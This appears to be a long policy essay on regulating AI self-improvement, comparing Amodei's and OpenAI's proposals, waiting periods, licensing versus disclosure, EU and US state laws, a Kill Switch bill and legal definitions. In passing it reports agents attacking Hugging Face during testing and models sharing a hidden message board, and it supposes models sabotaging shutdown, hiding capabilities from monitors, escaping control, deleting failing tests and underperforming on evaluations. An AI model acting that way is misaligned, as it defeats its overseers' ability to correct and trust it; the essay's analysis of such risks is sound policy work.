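Amodei's September essay came a few days later. He said he wrote it because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could turn on targets nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed embedded evaluators (independent assessors working inside a developer), then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

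The November essay turned part of this into an outline for legislation. The table compares the essay's five principles, largely as Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*, with what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's practice by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a frontier model before training or internal deployment starts; disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
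| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release, training and internal deployment | Tests models before release, as the other major developers do |
| Embedded evaluators | Admit outsiders with access close to an employee's | Agreed in October to assessment by METR |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones; an agency could extend the wait | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
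| Pacing the frontier | Stop at capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

The largest change since June is the power to block training and internal deployment. The June version would have let a company build a dangerous model and use it indefinitely for its own research, provided it did not release it. Companies would now have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a model or deploying it internally, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The plan also goes beyond the voluntary accord that Anthropic and other companies signed at the White House in September, as Scripps News notes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

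Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. A company can easily write a risk report that satisfies the letter of the law. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's statute but keeps a separate policy as its real one. He also says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Both complaints suggest that the power to block matters more than the paperwork, since an agency with that power can withhold approval until it gets the access it needs.

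### The waiting period

Under Amodei's outline, the engineers who trained Heron would have to keep building the next model with Heron's predecessor for another 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary version sets a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, safety work can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, so safety researchers would get a short head start on colleagues who want to make the next model more capable.

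Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's voluntary version is so short that it is almost worthless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the present and a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, which only just reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

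Even these figures are too high, as Häggström recognises, because research would continue during the wait. If the engineers would work twice as fast with Heron as with its predecessor, then during a 14-day wait they can still do work that would have taken seven days with Heron, so they lose only seven days. In general, a wait of *W* days delays research by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one.

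| Wait after each model | Delay over six generations if research stops | Delay if the new model would double research speed | Delay if it would add 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | about 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

The last column is probably closest to the present. The near-doubling that METR found in Anthropic's rate of improvement built up over several generations of models, so a single new one presumably adds much less. The delay may be smaller still if something else is holding up the work. Clark and a colleague argued in June that chips, power grids and bandwidth were the limits on progress, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. A team loses nothing by waiting for permission to use Heron if it is already waiting for chips, or if the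 company needs two weeks to approve Heron for internal use anyway.

The exemption for safety work could shorten the delay further. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, so a company would be tempted to classify research on them as safety work.

But the formula also supports Amodei's case. The more a new model outperforms the old one at research, the closer the delay comes to the full length of the wait. A waiting period therefore slows research little now and would slow it most in a runaway, when each model was far better than the last. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait would also limit developers to 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit them to four to six. No developer yet produces a new frontier model every two weeks, so Anthropic's version would limit the pace only after development sped up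 dramatically. Amodei claims roughly this for the wait, telling readers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called even the longer waiting periods "too fast", Common Dreams reported. In his view, nothing Amodei proposes would prevent a dramatic acceleration, and the industry could still come dangerously close to full self-improvement. An episode at OpenAI supports him. Mowshowitz reports in his August article that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. A waiting period protects people only if someone finds the faults before it ends, and this fault could easily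 have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

Amodei's defenders can answer that an agency could make the wait much longer, and that capability thresholds could delay a company until its safeguards were adequate. Neither Häggström's 84 days nor the longer figures include any delay from those thresholds. This answer is a good defence of the proposed law, but a much weaker defence of what Anthropic does on its own.

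Häggström's deeper objection is that the longer wait depends on what competitors do. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally, and he wants Anthropic to stop alone and explain why. Amodei answers that a company near the front can pull the others towards safer practices. He says he asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those firms then take an interest. That may work for practices that are easy to copy, but a rival seems less likely to copy a delay that gives it the lead.

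### What the pretraining delay bought

Anthropic's other voluntary measure probably slows the company more than the 14-day waiting period does. It moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January, and may postpone it again if safety and security have not improved enough. This six-week delay alone is half of what six 14-day waiting periods would add on Häggström's generous assumptions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is a long time when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

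The delay is a small test of whether developers can use extra time. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them. These are the company's own figures, and the number of issues is a poor guide to how serious they were. Still, they are some evidence that a developer can find worthwhile security work to do. It is much less certain that a developer can make comparable progress on alignment in six weeks, because researchers can't check a model's intentions as simply as a security team can check that it has fixed a vulnerability.

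### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. On that view, waiting would not be enough, because more time to study such a system would not make it understandable.

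OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure means a better model. Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

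The two companies differ most over who decides. Diario TI notes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between developers and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law and thinks self-regulation is insufficient. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should lie or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. A threshold that no outsider can measure or enforce depends on companies choosing to respect it, so Amodei's version is clearly stronger on this point.

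Both versions face an objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They argue that approving models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies would continue as before, "but now with a stamp of approval." Their group does not, however, think slowing down is itself impractical. According to a passage on its blog, the US government could already, with almost no preparation, make American companies pace their work.

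A defender of approval can reply that uncertainty is a reason to refuse, since the burden of proof lies with the developer. If regulators followed that rule, approval would work much like a ban on the most capable systems until the science improved. An agency could then lift the restriction case by case, without waiting for Congress. That flexibility also means that a company worth more than a trillion dollars would have to wear down only one agency.

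### Anthropic's lobbying

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but does not believe that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. This appears to be the draft that would have required the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge before halting a model and would have overridden certain state AI laws. Under that bill, a regulator could not have imposed a waiting period or refused a training run, the two powers that distinguish Amodei's November outline from the rules he supported earlier.

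Bullock thinks people at Anthropic now call the draft a mistake, but he does not find that explanation plausible. Others had already doubted the company's motives. When it called for a slowdown in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused it of trying to help its coming share sale by promoting an option it never planned to take. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its new shareholders may object to delays. It has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it in contracts described as non-cancellable, which would make any long pause expensive.

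Some of the record favours Anthropic. The company supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and its recent delays cost it money. In the November essay, Amodei said that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. This contradicts the October draft. He also promised to make passing as much of the outline as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests writing a bill that matches the essay and asking Anthropic to take a public position on it.

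The SAFE AI Act, already before Congress, is close to such a bill and covers both internal deployment and the pace of capability growth. Whether Anthropic lobbies for it, or for another bill with the same powers, will be better evidence of the company's intentions than a 14-day wait.

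## The case for disclosure and audits instead of permission

A licensing system works only if the regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and supporters of disclosure doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and foreign contributors, concluded that researchers still understand too little about the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe. An agency that had to approve or refuse Heron would be guessing, and its guess would be legally binding. A wrong refusal would deprive hospitals and businesses of a useful product, a loss nobody could measure, while a wrong approval would let the company point to its licence after an accident. Westover and Sheffield, who want companies to slow down, made a similar complaint about stamps of approval.

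A disclosure law requires less of the government. Heron's developer would publish its plan for managing severe risks, report its accidents and let an outside auditor examine its records, while training went ahead. Researchers could compare several companies' methods, and a legislature could later turn the successful ones into binding standards or repeal rules that proved useless. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took this cautious approach in a draft bill in June 2026. The bill's transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

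ControlAI objects that nobody can correct the rules after an accident that ends everything. Supporters of disclosure usually answer by adding a narrow power to stop a model that has already misbehaved. That is a good answer for accidents that start small, but it does nothing about one that is global and irreversible from the start. For that kind of harm, even the World Internet Conference report, which emphasises how little is known, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. How far disclosure is enough therefore depends largely on whether people can learn from the first serious accident.

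### Licensing and the concentration of power

Some opponents think that licences would do harm. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is the best-known version of this argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI, wrote it in reply to the licensing proposal that Anderljung and colleagues had published the same month.

Howard's argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will not be used for harm. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore deny the public the full model and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. Staff at the licensed companies could still adapt the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so the companies' lead would grow. A newcomer would need permission to build anything as good, and the established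 companies would have a strong incentive to influence the board that granted it. Howard thought such a board might become the most powerful group in the world.

He also expected that licensing would not keep models from dangerous people. A trained model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy. In 2023 a large company or a government could train its own for about $100 million, and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train one together. To prevent such pooling, governments would have to monitor personal computers. On this view, licensing would keep powerful AI from the law-abiding public but not from rich firms, states or thieves.

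Howard would regulate how people use AI. People who caused harm with it would be liable, and anyone who connected it to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose the connection. He would require safety checks before some of those connections, so he accepts a form of prior approval, but it applies to the laboratory rather than the model.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest recent version of the argument, which depends less on the fear that a few companies will dominate everyone else. It argues that restricting AI to a few developers makes society more fragile, because a flaw in one of the few models everyone relies on reaches a great many people at once. Nuclear engineers worry about the same kind of problem, which they call common-cause failure, and here it is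 in effect an argument against licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the effort into strengthening society's defences and gathering better evidence about risks.

It is less clear how much licensing would add to the existing concentration. Only a few companies train frontier models now, even without licensing, because of the cost. A company that can afford Heron's 10^27 operations can also afford lawyers to apply for a licence. The argument is stronger against low thresholds, such as the 10^25 operations in ControlAI's brief, and against rules that would stop developers from publishing their models for anyone to download.

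The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during OpenAI's own testing. This also weakens Howard's argument that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. Testing could be counted as use, but a law about use would then have to cover what happens inside the developer, which is most of what Howard wanted to leave alone.

### What the law already requires

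The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model's developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

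Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can fine a developer 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. But the developer needs no approval before training or release, and the Commission has to find grounds to intervene. The power to recall a model from the market also gives the Commission little control over a model that an American company uses only internally.

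American states have settled on the template California set with SB 53, a transparency act in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

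New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, applies from January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois then passed SB 315, which closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and that it also takes effect in January 2027.

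Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The long lead time gives auditors time to learn the work, but Heron's developer could train, use and replace the model before anyone had to audit the company.

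California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The state will require these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The law should help with the shortage of qualified auditors, but developers don't have to hire them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

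| Law | Who it covers | What developers disclose | Who checks | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Safety frameworks and serious incidents, to the AI Office | The AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Frameworks and model reports, to the public; incidents and internal-use risks, to the state | State officials | Fines; no approval |
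| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nearly the same; incidents within 72 hours | State officials | Fines; no approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nearly the same; incidents within 72 or 24 hours | State officials, and independent auditors from 2028 | No approval |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | What the assessment needs | Independent verification organisations | None |

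The three main state laws are similar, which weakens the common complaint that companies face a confusing patchwork. OpenAI has endorsed the laws' shared template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### The voluntary federal approach

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The test covers only cyber capabilities,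 so skill at designing pathogens or improving AI would not bring a model into the scheme.

The U.S. executive order on AI provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. This is narrower than the ban on mandatory preclearance described in Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Congress can still pass a licensing law and, as Linklaters points out, a president can revise or repeal the order at any time.

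Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people involved had pushed for mandatory testing instead of a voluntary scheme. The outlet's source said that David Sacks, who was advising from outside the White House, secured the voluntary version and a shorter testing window.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four "layers of controls and audits", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces:

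- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

These layers are much less independent of one another than the barriers in a nuclear plant, because the company runs the controls, employs the team, hires the auditor and chooses the committee from its own directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The accord does acknowledge that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

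The administration had been less open to that idea in February, when Utah was considering a disclosure law much like California's. Disclosure is the mildest position in this debate, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate.

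Congress may still make disclosure and audits mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Representative Sam Liccardo said that disclosure and outside audits were already drawing support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That support gives this approach an advantage over licensing, which can protect people only if it becomes law.

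The dispute has been over a provision in the bill, as introduced, that would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the argument of Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on smaller businesses. That is a fair point about AI rules in general, but the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which small businesses do not train.

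On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would reportedly require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan may need him less now because her party won both chambers in November.

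### A power to stop a model after an incident

Disclosure alone cannot stop a model, so a system based on it also needs some emergency power. The American government has already had to improvise one. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

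Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would replace that improvisation with a procedure. A company would need no permission to train or release a model, but it would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a dangerous account and shut the whole system down. The duty would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system and offer it to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million.

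The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- a model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down
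- a model escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of the four requires harm, so the government could sometimes act before any occurs. The last is very broad. Read literally, it might cover a coding assistant that deleted a failing test to appear successful, although the Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

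A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first. The bill also sets its damage threshold at $1 billion, ten times that of the Kill Switch Act. Both proposals let developers proceed without a licence, but they differ greatly in how quickly the government could act once something went wrong.

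The bill would do less than some of its supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk". In the bill's text, the credible-risk condition applies only to the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. The Secretary could give orders only after an incident.

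Lieu's office also presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, although the bill exempts incidents during structured testing. A government lawyer could argue that agents that broke into another company's systems were no longer in a test, because the bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so a court might disagree. The bill is also limited to systems offered to others, which would be easier to fix because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technologies every year and could then include models used internally.

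ControlAI's support for the bill as a first step shows that the bill settles little. An emergency power could accompany a licence or a ban. In a system based on disclosure, it would be the government's main way to stop a model.

### Which layers are missing

The table compares a full layered regime with the law and federal policy in place by early December 2026.

| Barrier | What exists | What is missing |
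|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence or self-improvement | Nothing | The whole barrier |
| Approval before training | Notification in the EU | A power to refuse |
| Control of internal deployment | Risk summaries sent to American states | Tests, approval and a waiting period |
| Approval before release | Published reports; voluntary federal testing | A power to refuse |
| Independent checks | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028; voluntary assessment elsewhere | Mandatory audits against a common safety standard |
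| Emergency stop | EU recall; improvised use of American export law | A purpose-built American power |

Most existing measures help people notice problems and leave prevention largely to the developer. Even detection is weaker than the statutes suggest. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference report had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A supporter of disclosure can reasonably say that governments should build this capacity before they attempt anything harder. But this gap also means that most governments that chose to wait for evidence would not yet have a dependable way to collect it.

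### Safety frameworks and Anthropic's pause pledge

If models do not need state approval, the main barrier to a dangerous one is the developer's own safety framework, the document that sets out how the company will assess risks and when it will stop. Working at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

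| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The criteria follow a model that SaferAI itself helped to develop, and a young industry was bound to score badly when compared with nuclear power. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. Their detailed findings are more useful than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which would let all of them lower their standards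 together.

Vague wording in a company's framework matters more once the law enforces that framework. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a promise to consider something "as appropriate". Audits do not necessarily solve this problem, because an auditor who checks a company against its own safety plan could truthfully certify that it had followed a plan that required very little. The June draft of the federal bill would have had auditors do this kind of check, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits too.

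A company can also drop a precise promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

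Anthropic made the change openly, and its reasoning is plausible, but that reasoning is also a good argument for a law that binds every developer. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it only requires a large developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, though no pledge required it to. On this evidence, a voluntary pledge does not reliably predict whether a developer will stop.

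Instead of licensing, supporters of disclosure could propose a law that prescribes what a framework must contain, using commitments that at least one company has already made. A company that adopted all of them would score 54%, three times the median, and no regulator would have to judge whether any particular model was safe. This would help most with governance, where good examples already exist, and least with analysing and evaluating risks, where the best practices of all 12 companies combined reach only 39%. A licensing authority would have to base its decisions on that same analysis.

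## Can a law define and detect AI self-improvement?

A law that bans, slows or monitors AI self-improvement has to describe it in words that a court can apply to events inside a company. "Recursive self-improvement" is a poor legal term because it refers to a process that runs over several generations of models, whereas a prosecutor has to point to something a particular company did. There are roughly five ways to identify self-improvement.

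A law could define AI self-improvement by activity, which would cover any use of AI to build or improve AI, or by human involvement, which would cover only the work that AI does without people. A legislature could instead intervene once AI has made research a certain amount faster, or regulate any model that is able to do the research, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A rule based on time would leave the activity legal but make a company wait before using a new model for it.

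Most proposals mix these types. ControlAI's brief would forbid AI from improving or developing other AI, a definition by activity, but its list of the regulator's powers mentions only the much narrower "autonomous self-improvement". According to Stan, Ro Khanna's planned bill, as summarized, would forbid recursive self-improvement, and would also forbid any model that alters its own shutdown controls, its containment or its core objectives. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, described in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, makes self-improvement a reason to report a model. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses it to define what federal testers should look for.

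| Proposal | Words that draw the line | Type | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's brief | AI "should not improve or develop other AI systems" | Activity | Ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill, in the sponsors' release | The capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans" | Capability and human involvement | Immediate halt |
| Sanders–Casar bill, first precursor | The capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Capability, with an element of result | Ban |
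| Khanna's planned bill, in summary | Models that recursively self-improve, or change their own controls "on their own" | Activity and human involvement | Ban until an agency approves |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, in summary | Evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate" the development of more powerful AI | Capability and result | Report to the government |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | The capability "to autonomously facilitate or conduct research" on AI | Capability | Testing |
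| Amodei's outline | A wait before a much more capable model may improve later ones | Time | Delay |

None of these proposals gives a number for how much faster research must become, and small differences in wording also matter. Suppose the company behind Heron tells the model to build a better version of itself and leaves it alone for a month. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A defence lawyer could argue that the original instruction was human input. The Monitoring Act uses the phrase "without human review". The instruction would not count as review, but a quick look at the finished model might. The phrase "instead of humans" is wider than either, because even a program that corrects typing errors does something that a person used to do.

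ControlAI's wording also has a gap, because the ban mentions only "other" AI systems and so wouldn't cover a model that improved itself by adjusting its own internal numbers. ControlAI clearly means to forbid this too, but drafters would have to add it to a criminal statute.

### Six test cases

The table applies each type of definition to six ways of using AI in AI development. It assumes Heron is a new model that can do AI research without help.

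| Case | Activity | Human involvement | Result | Capability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer uses Heron as an assistant to write training code | Yes | No | Depends on the speed-up | Yes | Yes, during the wait |
| Heron writes training data for its successor | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the speed-up | Yes | Yes, during the wait |
| A conventional program tunes a model's settings overnight | If the program counts as AI | Yes, read literally | Rarely | No | No |
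| A specialised AI designs faster chips | Probably not | Not if engineers approve the design | If the measure includes hardware | Probably not | Probably not |
| Copies of Heron run experiments under supervision | Yes | No | Depends on the speed-up | Yes | Yes, during the wait |
| Copies of Heron build a successor alone | Yes | Yes | Depends on the speed-up | Yes | Yes, during the wait |

A definition based on activity treats a programmer using an AI assistant the same as AI agents working alone. ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, tries to avoid this by forbidding AI only from playing a "major role" in improving AI. An assistant could still correct typing errors and write trivial functions, but a language model could not optimise its own parameters. Many uses fall between these examples. Many programmers now let an assistant write a function and then edit it. They could have written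 the function themselves more slowly, so the size of the AI's role depends on how much time it saved. A short program that searches for the best training settings is trivial to write, yet it may improve the model considerably. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their own uses as minor.

Training data is also difficult, but because of its volume. If Heron writes millions of worked examples, engineers may choose the topics and check a sample, but nobody can read them all, so whether people "reviewed" the data depends on whether checking a sample is enough. For automated tuning, a literal rule about human involvement would be too broad, because an ordinary search program that runs all night with nobody present would count as self-improvement. Congress could exempt such programs by limiting the law to general-purpose models above a certain capability.

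Most of the definitions leave out AI that designs chips. Faster chips let a company train a larger model for the same money, so an AI that designs them indirectly helps to improve AI. A law that covered every indirect contribution would also cover AI that designs cooling systems and power stations. Leaving out chip design is probably sensible, but the law would then not cover a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips are used to train better AI.

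Measuring the result avoids arguments over which tools matter, but the measurement comes late. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a blog post about proposals to ban human-level AI, objects that a law defined by human extinction could not take effect until nobody was left to enforce it. The objection is weaker for a law defined by faster AI progress, because people would still be alive to enforce it. But a regulator needs months of data to recognise a faster pace, and by then the company has built the models that the faster research made possible. The cause may also be unclear, because a company that doubles its supply of chips would progress faster without any help from AI.

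The lawyer would rather set thresholds for dangerous abilities, as precise as those in nuclear agreements, which use figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. Developers who crossed a threshold would be liable regardless of intent. According to the post, companies would probably treat a vague rule as they treat tax law, staying technically legal while achieving perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

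That is a strong argument for testing capability, but a regulator would first have to invent a way to measure it. It might give each model a fixed set of research tasks and set a pass mark. But the score would depend on the tools and time the model received, and a company could train a model to do badly. Sanders and Casar anticipated part of this problem in their first definition of superintelligence, which included systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. A law on self-improvement could do the same, but this would lead to more argument about what "easily" means.

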